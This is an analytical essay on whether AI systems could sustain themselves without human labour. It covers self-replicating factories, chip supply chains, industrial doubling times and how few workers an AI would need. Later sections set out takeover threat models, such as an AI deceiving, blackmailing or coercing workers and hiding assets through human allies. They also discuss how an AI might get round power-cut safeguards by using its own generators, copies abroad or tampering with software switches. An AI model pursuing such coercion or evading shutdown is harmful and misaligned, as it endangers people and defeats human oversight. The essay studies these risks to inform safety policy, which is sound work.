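The tape describes only the body. The machine uses it first as instructions and later as a pattern to copy, so the tape never has to describe itself. If M is the body and d(M) is its description, the machine starts as M + d(M), builds a second M by following d(M), and then copies d(M). The result is another M + d(M), which can repeat the process. Living cells do something similar when they read their DNA to make proteins and copy it separately before they divide.

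Von Neumann described the kinematic machine only informally. He worked out the mathematics for a simulated version on a grid of squares. Each square has 29 possible states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours.

Von Neumann's proof shows that self-replication is logically possible but leaves open whether it can be engineered, because his kinematic machine is supplied with ready-made parts. Freitas and Gilbreath's team pointed out that the task becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. A robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot could be said to reproduce. The engineer George Friedman complained, in a passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech, Part 3*, that people had often assured him self-replication was easy because von Neumann had already supplied the blueprint.

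### Closure

Engineers use "closure" to mean how much of itself a production system can make. A factory with full closure makes all its own materials and parts, generates its own energy and controls all its own processes. *Are self replicating machines feasible?* adds that the factory must also make every tool it uses to make the parts.

To maintain itself, a factory must make every type of part at least as fast as it wears them out. If it wears out 100 bearings a year and makes only 80, it will eventually run down. Designers therefore look for shortages and add machines to fix them, but the new machines need parts of their own, which may create new shortages. They have to repeat the process until the factory can make enough of every part.

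*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit as an early factory that came close to self-sufficiency. Henry Ford shipped in iron ore, coal and rubber from his own mines and plantations, and his workers made the steel, glass, tyres and engines on the site. But the complex made cars, and building a second River Rouge would have been much harder.

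The industrial economy as a whole can reproduce itself, since its factories are built with products from other factories, but it relies on human workers. An AI would need to automate nearly all of that economy or find a smaller set of industries that could supply one another and run without people.

### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed attempt to design such a set came from Freitas and Gilbreath's team, which planned a factory on the Moon in 1980. A spacecraft would land a 100-tonne "seed". Robots would melt the soil into paving slabs and dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which would separate it into useful elements. Other sections would cast and machine parts and assemble them into new equipment, under a roof of solar cells. The seed would need 1.7 megawatts and take a year to copy itself. After ten years of doubling, the factory would be 1,024 times its original size, with a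 power supply of about 1.7 gigawatts.

Later authors disagree about how much of itself this factory was meant to make. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) write that the design did not attempt full closure. Freitas and Merkle say that it aimed for 100% of materials, parts and energy, though people on Earth might supply some of the control. Freitas co-edited the original study, so he should know its aims better than most. He and Merkle trace the lower figures of 90 to 96% to other studies, which looked at space factories that did not copy themselves.

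In theory, the team's lunar factory could supply 100% of its own materials, because the design avoided rare elements and the team checked that the factory could extract the rest from lunar soil. Proving that it could also make all of its own parts would have required an inventory of every part, down to the screws and springs, and the team offered only a general argument that this was plausible. Freitas and Gilbreath also say that a lunar factory might be uneconomic without a few people there to deal with unforeseen faults.

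A factory with 96% closure can make 96% of the mass of a copy of itself, so each 100-tonne copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. Even this small gap requires large imports as the system grows. Ten doublings would add 1,023 copies and require 4,092 tonnes of imports, about half of them in the last doubling.

| Closure | Imports per copy | Imports over ten doublings | Doublings until imports outweigh the first factory |
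|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes | 4 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes | 5 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes | 7 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 102 tonnes | 10 |

An AI population that stayed the same size would be much easier to sustain than a growing one. If imported parts last ten years, a single factory at 96% closure would use 0.4 tonnes of them a year, so a 20-tonne store would last 50 years if the parts didn't spoil. Such a population still wouldn't be self-sufficient by Cotra's definition.

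Engineers call parts that a system must get from outside "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that people can't make for themselves. Chips are the usual example. They weigh almost nothing, so they are cheap to ship, but the equipment that makes them weighs many tonnes. Freitas and Gilbreath's team nevertheless included a 7-tonne chip plant in the lunar seed, which would use about 20 kilowatts of power. At the time, a typical microprocessor had tens of thousands of transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, and the manufacturer of the lithography machines used for such chips says one machine weighs about 180 tonnes, more than the entire lunar seed.

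### Starting with a cruder factory

Metzger and colleagues propose starting with a factory that can't copy itself and improving it over six generations. The first generation weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth control at first. It builds a second generation from alloys so poor that each machine has to be 2.5 times as heavy as in the first. Later generations use better materials and make more of their own electronics, from 90% in the third generation to 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth.

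In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, rockets carry between 12 and 41 tonnes to the Moon over about 20 years, depending on how fast the factory grows. They calculated that if the factory never made its own chips, shipments would grow exponentially until even objects as light as chips cost too much to launch. In their plan, the factory's fourth generation therefore builds lithography machines and its fifth makes chips. They accept that these chips would hold fewer transistors than ones from Earth.

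Their model, which they call very rough, is a spreadsheet that tracks mass, energy and production time. It counts chip-making equipment by weight but doesn't show that the equipment could be built from lunar materials. It also depends heavily on printer speed, assuming half a kilogram an hour when commercial printers then managed 0.10 to 0.15. At the slower rate, each generation might need as long as ten years to make the next. The most difficult step relies on robots improving until they can build lithography machines as easily as people do.

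An AI on Earth could follow the same plan, using salvaged electronics instead of the shipments. It would have air, water, scrap metal and existing factories, none of which the Moon offers. But in the plan, people guide the early generations of machines and design each new set, and the AI would have to do both itself.

### From quartz to a finished server

The path to a modern accelerator passes through several industries, and in some of them only one or two companies can do the work.

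| Stage | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Furnaces turn quartz into silicon, and chemical plants purify it to about one foreign atom in ten billion | A few firms, including Wacker and Hemlock |
| Wafers | Machines melt the silicon, pull it into a single crystal, then slice and polish it | Five firms make most of the world's supply |
| Lithography | Light projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating | ASML alone for the finest patterns; Japanese firms make most of the coatings |
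| Etching and deposition | Machines remove or add layers of material, over many hundreds of steps | Mainly Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron |
| Memory | Other factories make memory chips and stack them | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | Machines mount the processor and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring | TSMC does most of it for AI chips |
| Server | Workers and machines fit the modules to boards with power supplies and cooling | Foxconn, Quanta and several others |

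Cotra's outline of this chain starts with high-purity quartz from specialised mines. Most of that quartz goes into the crucibles that hold the molten silicon, while the silicon can come from more ordinary deposits. The crucibles wear out quickly, and the purest quartz for them comes mostly from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024, both of its main producers had to stop for a time, but manufacturers had enough stock to keep going.

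ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Inside each one, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, making them emit light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors, which the German firm Zeiss polishes to nearly atomic smoothness. Each machine has around 100,000 parts from a very large number of suppliers. To replace one without people, an AI would also have to reproduce much of that supply network, or make do with an older kind of lithography.

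Chip packaging has bottlenecks too. The base under most advanced processors contains layers of an insulating film, and nearly all of that film comes from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. Another material could probably replace it, but engineers would have to test it for months to make sure it didn't crack as the chips heated and cooled.

### How automated chip factories are

Fabs already need very few people to handle wafers. Sealed pods carry up to 25 wafers each along rails under the ceiling, and software routes each pod to its next machine. The machine loads the wafers and downloads its settings, which other software adjusts when measurements drift.

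A chip fab still employs a lot of people. The figures below are the direct jobs that companies announced, so they leave out the staff that equipment makers station at the fab.

| Factory | Planned wafers a month | Planned jobs | Wafers a month per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (first plan, 2020) | 20,000 | 1,600 | 12.5 |
| TSMC and partners, Kumamoto, Japan (two fabs) | 100,000 | 3,400 | 29 |
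| Intel, Ohio (two fabs) | not announced | 3,000 | |
| Bosch, Dresden | not announced | 700 | |

The Japanese fabs need fewer people per wafer partly because most of their chips are older designs that take fewer steps to make. Bosch's fab, which opened in 2021, makes chips for cars. The company promotes it as highly automated, and the jobs it describes there are mostly monitoring production and maintaining the machines.

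Much of the remaining work is maintenance. Etching leaves deposits inside the vacuum chamber, so technicians regularly open it, clean it, replace worn rings and seals, and run test wafers before production starts again. Other staff look after the supplies of ultrapure water and toxic gases. Engineers investigate when the share of working chips falls, which can mean tracing a defect back through hundreds of steps.

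Machines are beginning to take over some of the maintenance in chip factories. In December 2024, Lam Research announced a robot arm on a mobile base that replaces worn parts, tightens the screws of vacuum seals and cleans off deposits inside the company's etching machines. A technician or engineer operates it. According to press reports, Samsung wants fabs that run without people by 2030.

Replacing only the chips that fail would take very little of a fab's output. At a 9% yearly failure rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators loses 9,000 a year. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100. If half of them worked, 300 wafers would be enough, and a fab that makes 20,000 a month produces that many in less than half a day, though the accelerators would also need memory from another fab. But a fab can't shrink to match such a small order, because each chip has to pass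 through the same range of machines whether the order is for 9,000 or 9 million. It would make sense to run the fab briefly and store the output, if the machines could stand idle between runs.

Chip factories are hard to restart after they stop. A winter storm cut the power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, and production took about six weeks to return to near normal, even though Samsung had its whole staff and all its suppliers to help.

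### What happens when the experts are missing

Lee's thought experiment, in which the chip industry loses all its workers, depends on those workers knowing things that nobody else does, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. AI Impacts adds that other organisations have found this expertise hard to copy.

TSMC's expansion into Arizona is the closest thing to a test. The company broke ground in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman postponed production to 2025 because too few workers had the skills to install the equipment, and said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. The company had also trained hundreds of American engineers in Taiwan, many for a year or more. Volume production began in late 2024. That October, a TSMC executive said the share of working chips in Arizona was about four percentage points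 higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan.

So TSMC did transfer the knowledge to Arizona, in less than four years. Some of that time went on permits and labour disputes rather than teaching, and TSMC built its first Japanese fab in less than two years. But in both countries, people who already knew the work moved with the machines, whereas Lee's thought experiment assumes those people are gone.

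A closer match is Fogbank, a secret material used in US nuclear weapons. Around 2000 the United States needed more of it, having last made it in the 1980s. Government auditors later reported that few records of the process remained and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method as well as they could, but the material they made didn't work properly. They eventually found that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, which even the original workers hadn't known. Recovering the process took most of a decade and tens of millions of dollars. Fogbank was a single material, and an advanced chip depends on hundreds of processes. However, a well-funded team that treated the job as urgent from the start might have gone faster.

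For decades, Intel has used a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new fab reproduces the equipment, settings and even pipe layouts of the one where engineers developed the process. Intel does this because nobody can be sure in advance which details matter. Some of the knowledge needed to make chips is in the factory itself, so an AI would inherit it by taking over a working fab, but not if it had to build a new one with different materials.

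Cotra expects AI to gain this knowledge through training on fab work and through trial and error. Lee accepts that an AI might already have the information by then, in which case his thought experiment would no longer apply. Fabs are a promising place for such training because their machines record thousands of sensor readings for every wafer, though these recordings capture the work technicians do by hand much less well.

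In 2023, engineers at Lam Research tested a form of learning by trial and error with a contest in a computer simulation of an etching process. Each experiment had a price, and the goal was to find settings that worked for the least money. The best human engineer spent $105,000. Optimisation programs that started with no knowledge of etching beat this in fewer than one in twenty attempts. When an experienced engineer made the first rough choices and a program did the fine adjustment, the cost fell by about half. Experience mattered most at the start, when there was little data. Today's models have been trained on a great deal of text about etching, so they would probably start from a better position than those programs did. Repeating the contest with today's models could measure how much better.

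These cases make it unlikely that an AI could restart advanced chipmaking quickly if it had never done the work before. They give little reason to doubt that an AI could do so if it had already run fabs alongside people for several years.

### Using simpler chips

An AI could avoid some of these problems by going back to older chips. Google's first TPU, which went into service in 2015, was designed for AI but didn't require extreme ultraviolet lithography.

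| | First Google TPU | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing generation | 28 nanometres | 4 nanometres |
| 8-bit operations per second, at most | 92 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Rated power | 75 watts | 700 watts |
| Operations per joule | 1.2 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Data read from memory per second | 34 gigabytes | 3,350 gigabytes |

Twenty-two of the old chips would match one H100 in arithmetic speed and use about 2.4 times as much electricity. Memory is the greater problem. A language model has to reread its weights for every word fragment it produces, unless it serves many users together, and matching the speed at which one H100 reads data would take 99 of the old chips. Designers could narrow this gap by adding memory connections, which don't require finer transistors.

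Chips at 28 nanometres still come from large, complicated factories. The lithography machines use a longer wavelength than the newest ones, and Nikon makes them as well as ASML, but the factory still needs pure wafers, special coatings and a clean room. To avoid needing these, an AI would have to use even older chips. Intel's Pentium processor of 1993 could do at most 66 million calculations a second and used about 15 watts. A model with a billion parameters needs about 2 billion calculations for each word fragment, so 30 Pentiums at full speed could produce one fragment a second on about 450 watts. A model a hundred times larger would need 3,000 of them and 45 kilowatts. An AI could plan a repair at that speed, but it would struggle to control a robot's hands, which need many adjustments every second.

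Chips can already be made on a small scale. AIST, a Japanese research institute, has developed a "minimal fab" that processes half-inch wafers without a clean room, in a row of machines each about 30 centimetres wide. In 2021 the American hobbyist Sam Zeloof made a chip with 100 transistors in his parents' garage, with features about as large as those on Intel's first processor of 1971. He bought his wafers and chemicals, and much of his equipment came second-hand from industry. Neither line comes close to producing all its own equipment and materials, but both show that a chip line need not cost $20 billion if its owner accepts far fewer transistors.

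If an AI population moved to chips with a hundredth of the performance, the same number of chips could run only a hundredth as many copies at the same speed, which would leave less computing power for rebuilding. The AIs would do better to keep their modern chips for as long as possible and use old-fashioned ones for pumps, motors and power supplies, where a simple controller is enough.

### How fast a robot-run industry could double

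If machines could do all the work, the next constraint would be how quickly the industry could reproduce itself. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, describe a first period in which AI directs human workers, followed by factories that robots run on their own and perhaps later by molecular machines. They estimate that fully automated industry could double in about a year.

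The most detailed calculation is by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. With a single industry the method is simple. If $100 of machinery can make $60 worth of new machinery a year, after replacing what wears out, and all of it goes straight to work, the stock grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 1.2 years. With about 400 industries, the calculation looks for the mix in which all of them can grow at the same rate, *g*:

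output = materials used up + replacement of worn equipment + *g* × equipment in use

Von Neumann also worked out the theory for this. The highest possible *g* is the economy's maximum rate of self-reproduction. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* calculates this rate for 2017 American production methods, assuming robots cost $30,000 each and there are enough computers to do the workers' thinking.

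| | Factories run at the highest level they could sustain in an emergency | Factories run every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| All output goes into growth | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The result holds up under large changes in some of its assumptions. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time is still only a little over two years, assuming factories are used as much as they are today and not counting construction delays. A later instalment, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, allows for cheaper and more suitable production methods and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

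These speeds apply to an economy that has already been restructured, whereas today's factories make too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that total output would take several years to double at first, and that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot output doubles about every three years, averaged across all types. The supply of precision reducers, the compact gearboxes in robot joints, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times the present level, and output can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open.

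One reader of Binder's series thought that chip production could plausibly be the main bottleneck, though it was unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth. Another suggested that extreme ultraviolet lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that production of less advanced chips could grow much more easily. Binder doubted that chips would be the bottleneck, because they are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs and the industry could make up for long delays by starting more production at once. But he conceded that the tables might hide a chip shortage inside a broader category. The tables measure industries in dollars and treat a chip for a washing machine and a chip for a data centre as products of the same industry. The calculation also ignores trade, although in 2017 the United States imported many of its chips and bought its most advanced lithography machines from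 the Netherlands. A missing machine can stop all the production that depends on it, even if it accounts for only 0.1% of spending.

The calculation's assumption about construction time is also weak for chip factories. It assumes an average delay of six months before money spent on a building becomes useful, which corresponds to about a year of construction. TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three years from groundbreaking to volume production. Robots working day and night could shorten that. Most of the economy uses simpler buildings, so this objection affects the growth of computing more than the growth of steel or cement.

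Energy may limit growth more than chips do. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* finds that, with current technology, energy production takes longer than any other sector to produce output worth as much as the equipment it uses. If a power plant and its supply chain take two years to produce enough to build another, the economy can't double in less than about 1.4 years, even if all of that output goes into new plants.

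Forecasts of this kind have failed before. Freitas and Merkle quote one of partly self-replicating pilot plants on the Moon and in space by 2000, with doubling times as short as two months. Binder's figures have a firmer basis because they come from existing factories, but they rest on the disputed assumption that robots and AI can do every job.

He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good reply to economists who doubt that growth would be fast, but it doesn't apply if there are no people, because the task that machines couldn't do would stop production however well they did the rest.

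## How few people would be enough

An AI that still needed people might need far fewer than it has now. In a conversation with Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee doesn't dispute the figure. Cotra would like researchers to work out the number properly by asking how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. They could repeat the count as machines take over more of the work.

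Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, measures dependence differently, by the share of an industry's output that would be lost if its workers left. So far that share has been 100% in every major industry. Tractors have multiplied harvests, but they would not plough a field if everyone stopped farming. Cotra defines "adequacy" as the point when machines could first produce anything at all by themselves. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow an industry more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise output, as it already would in computer chess. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and expects chip and power production to reach it later.

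Having enough people to keep production going might not sustain an AI population, because output also has to be high enough to replace whatever wears out. If the loss of people cut chip production by 95%, it could in the long run support only a twentieth as many chips. Even that assumes that production of power and cooling equipment fell by no more than 95%.

### Who the tens of millions are

Few of these people work in data centres. Information Age cites an estimate that an AI data centre employs 15 to 300 people, with one permanent job for every US$33 million invested in a large, efficient site. Meta expects its US$50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana to employ 7,500 people during construction and 1,000 afterwards. At one job per US$33 million, a site planned in Queensland would have about 700 permanent jobs, but its backers promise 1,400, plus 2,100 for cleaners, gardeners and others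 in the community.

Far more people work upstream, in chipmaking and energy. An advanced chip factory employs about 2,050 to 2,550 engineers and technicians, according to McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent*. The SEMI Foundation, the chip industry's training charity, projects that the industry will need 2.6 million workers by 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 22.6 million people working in electricity, according to Power Peak Digest. The IEA's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025) puts the total for the whole energy sector, including electricity, oil, gas and coal, at 76 million.

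Most of these people mainly serve customers other than data centres. Data centres use about 2% of the world's electricity, and 2% of the electricity workforce is about 450,000 people. But the workforce couldn't be cut in that proportion, because a transmission line needs the same maintenance whether a data centre takes 2% of the power or all of it. Electricity and chips together employ about 25 million people, which is within the range of Cotra's guess even before counting miners, hauliers or machine builders. An AI that closed most of the grid and kept a few power stations would need far fewer people.

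The workers also need other people to feed, treat and teach them. In 2010 the science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that maintaining today's level of technology takes between 100 million and a billion people. His upper figure is roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, 2010). The lower figure is still high because, he argues, civil aviation alone might take half a million people, and even a trade with only 500 specialists has to train about 20 new ones a year (quoted in Equitable Growth, *Should-Read*). The economist John Quiggin sees no reason to think a billion would be too few (*A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, 2025).

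Stross and Quiggin were thinking about societies that exist for their own members. An AI might not need airlines, and it could do much of the teaching itself. If it needed people for only the ten years it took to finish building its robots, it wouldn't have to train a second generation.

### A staffing calculation

Cotra thinks thousands of people might one day be enough. She imagines an AI industry with millions of robots, where people do only the awkward jobs left over, much as workers in highly automated factories still pick things up and put them down.

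Suppose there are a million robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, and every hour of work leads to 0.05 hours of repair. That is roughly what a robot would need if it broke down once a week and took four hours to fix. Other robots do most of the repairs, but 2% of the repair time needs a person.

1,000,000 × 4,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 4 million human hours a year

At 2,000 hours a year each, that is full-time work for 2,000 people. They would work one hour for every thousand the robots worked, or 0.1%. The calculation covers only robot repair, so any other job that robots couldn't do would raise this share. The table shows how the number of workers changes with the share and the number of robots.

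| Robots | People do 0.01% as many hours | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 million | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 billion | 200,000 | 2 million | 20 million |

Lee expects people to keep at least 1% of the work. With a billion robots, the upper end of his range, that would take 20 million people. So Cotra's and Lee's figures differ partly because they picture AI economies of different sizes. But Lee also doubts that thousands of people would be enough for an economy with only millions of robots, because the work is spread across the world, at sites such as remote mines and broken cables.

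If the million robots work at 50,000 sites, with 20 at each, a site needs a person for only 80 hours a year, or two working weeks. If each site has its own resident worker, the number of workers rises from 2,000 to 50,000, and most of them have little to do. If somebody has to be on duty at every site day and night, each site needs more than four people and the total is about 220,000.

Travelling crews would further reduce the number of people needed. If each repair takes four hours and the round trip takes eight, repairs and travel would take 12 million hours a year, enough work for 6,000 people. This works only if the faults can wait. A site with one broken robot out of 20 can wait a week for a technician, but a site with a burst coolant pipe can't. An AI could therefore reduce the number of people it needed by keeping spare robots and parts at every site, which would be easier than making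 robots that never needed help.

Today's building boom gives some support to Lee's point about distance. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that specialised workers will move to new sites over time, but in the short run a local shortage could delay projects and leave expensive equipment idle.

### People directed through an earpiece

A resident worker at a remote site would need to do electrical work one week and plumbing the next. Cotra suggests that AI could supply the expertise. Workers would wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI could see what they were doing and give them instructions, and none of them would need to be a semiconductor engineer. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost. He puts the number of workers at tens of millions, but says he hasn't worked it out.

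A worker could learn through an earpiece which valve to close first or what a warning light means. Spoken directions would help less with manual skill. Someone who has never welded will make bad welds at first, however good the instructions are, and a camera doesn't show how tight a screw feels. Spoken directions would therefore work better for replacing parts than for making them.

How far AI would reduce the workforce depends on how much better the best workers are than the rest. According to a reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, David Manheim thinks the essay relies too heavily on the assumption that workers' abilities follow a normal distribution, in which hardly anyone is far above average. If the best workers are many times more productive than the average, an AI that brought others closer to their level would get much more work out of the same number of people.

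AI supervisors would be plentiful. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. Even with Lee's tens of millions of workers, several copies could watch each one.

An AI could pay people to do this work. Twenty thousand workers at $100,000 a year would cost $2 billion a year, or 4% of the price of the Hyperion site. But wages motivate people only while there is something to buy, so after a collapse the AI would have to provide food, medicine and shelter itself.

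According to Karnofsky's essay, an AI could also deceive people about what they were working for, blackmail them, or promise to treat them better once it was in charge. It could give its allies valuable inventions and ask them to rent servers and buy land. The property would officially belong to the allies, so the authorities might not notice anything unusual.

Lee doesn't think people would put up with taking orders from an AI all day, and hopes they wouldn't. That is reasonable to expect if the AI needs tens of millions of people, or about one in 400 worldwide. But if it needs 2,000, that is only one person in four million. Cotra's main reason for tracking the number of people needed is that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

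A small workforce would also give each worker more power. If 200 people refused to work, an AI with 20 million workers would barely be affected, but one with 2,000 might lose every electrician on a continent. Forced workers would be especially risky, because anyone repairing a power supply can also wreck it. An AI that relied on coercion would probably need extra workers and parts to replace those it lost.

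### Control without independence

AI systems could hold power over people while still needing their labour, so Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place. Being needed gives people power only if they can collectively refuse to work and survive the consequences. Plantation owners in the American South needed enslaved workers to grow their cotton but still controlled them.

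The computer scientist David Duvenaud has a more positive view of what dependence has done in the past. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, and that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." But he also attributes this good treatment to freedom and private property having been the most effective way to make an economy grow. The need for labour protected people much less where rulers could force them to work. An AI that could direct every movement of an unskilled worker might have little economic reason to leave that worker free.

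The protection might also cover very few people. An AI that needed 220,000 workers would have a reason to keep about one person in 36,000 alive. This need would prevent human extinction, at least while it lasted, but would give the AI no reason to spare everyone else. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects the need for workers to be temporary.

### Whether to keep AI dependent on purpose

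If AI's dependence on people gives them some leverage, they could try to keep that leverage by delaying AI's independence. Yamakawa warns that this could entrench a conflict with any AI designed to survive long-term, though he suggests that AI might avoid a conflict by successfully promoting the technologies it needs. People who saw AI as humanity's successor, or as a pioneer in space, might even want to help it do so. Yamakawa also warns of a severe ethical danger that AI might force people to work for it while it still depends on them.

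People have ordinary reasons to build self-sustaining machines too. Yamakawa mentions space probes, deep-sea military systems and software that manages power grids for decades, all of which would benefit from being able to repair and preserve themselves. A policy of keeping AI dependent on people would have to restrict these uses or stop the technology from spreading beyond them. Countries and companies would also have to limit automation together, because any one of them could gain by automating first.

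Other proposals rely on control of the electricity supply. A very large data centre needs land, transformers and usually a grid connection, which can't be copied or moved like software. Some people who work on AI safety therefore suggest that governments require operators to disclose what a site will run and who will use it before it gets a large grid connection. Inspectors would check the answers, and officials would have a tested way to cut the power in an emergency. The grid company would control the connection, while a separate authority would judge whether an AI system was dangerous.

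Electricity companies already have similar powers for other purposes. Hydro-Québec can make cryptocurrency miners cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. During a winter emergency in February 2021, the Texas grid operator disconnected about 10,500 megawatts of customer demand to prevent a wider collapse.

Cutting the grid supply wouldn't necessarily stop an AI, though. A site with its own gas turbines could keep running, and a 100-megawatt site that reduced its load to 1 megawatt might run on its backup generators for months. Officials would need a way to shut down the turbines and generators too, preferably by hand, since an AI might interfere with a software-controlled switch. They would also have to know whether hospitals or emergency services relied on the same building. The AI could also have copies in other countries.

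Such a safeguard would be most useful against an AI that still needed large sites that are easy to identify. It could force the AI to win over staff or secure another power source before acting, and give people more time to notice. But the threat of a power cut would also make an independent power supply more valuable to an AI that wanted to keep running, which is the conflict Yamakawa worries about.

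### What Cotra and Lee would watch

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what evidence would show which of them is right about robots. The table gives recent values where they exist.

| Measure | Latest value |
|---|---|
| Quality of robot hands | No widely used score; makers mostly publish videos of tasks they chose |
| Humanoid robots made each year | About 13,000 in 2025, by Omdia's estimate |
| Price of a humanoid | $16,000 to $20,000 for two of the cheaper models |
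| Cost of keeping one running | Makers rarely publish failure rates or repair costs |
| Automation of chip factories | About 10 to 18 wafers a month for each engineer or technician, from McKinsey's figures |
| Automation of data centre repairs | Robots at Meta swap some cables under supervision |
| People needed to sustain AI | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess |

Lee's forecast depends heavily on measures of how well robots work and how much they cost to maintain, but these measures are the least developed. The number of robots sold can't replace them, because a humanoid that spends most of its life under repair counts the same as one that works all year.

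Cotra and Lee disagree about how to interpret progress in specialised machines. Lee treats humanoids as the early warning. If robotics improved quickly but factories built few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that companies were still pairing fixed machines with people and that the people would remain essential. If humanoids took over a growing share of jobs, he could imagine them doing everything after a decade or so. Cotra would count any machine, humanoid or specialised, as an early warning if it took over a step in making chips or power. If neither kind did, she would expect slower progress overall. She accepts that the last steps may need humanoids or something more exotic.

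Employment figures are a poor substitute for the count she wants. The IEA finds that the electricity sector added 3.9 million jobs in five years, half of them in solar power, and Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* reports that the chip industry needs about a million more skilled workers by 2030. Both industries are growing, so they could be hiring more people while needing fewer for each chip or megawatt. An AI population could even come to need fewer people while more people work for it, if many of those workers do jobs that machines could take over in an emergency.
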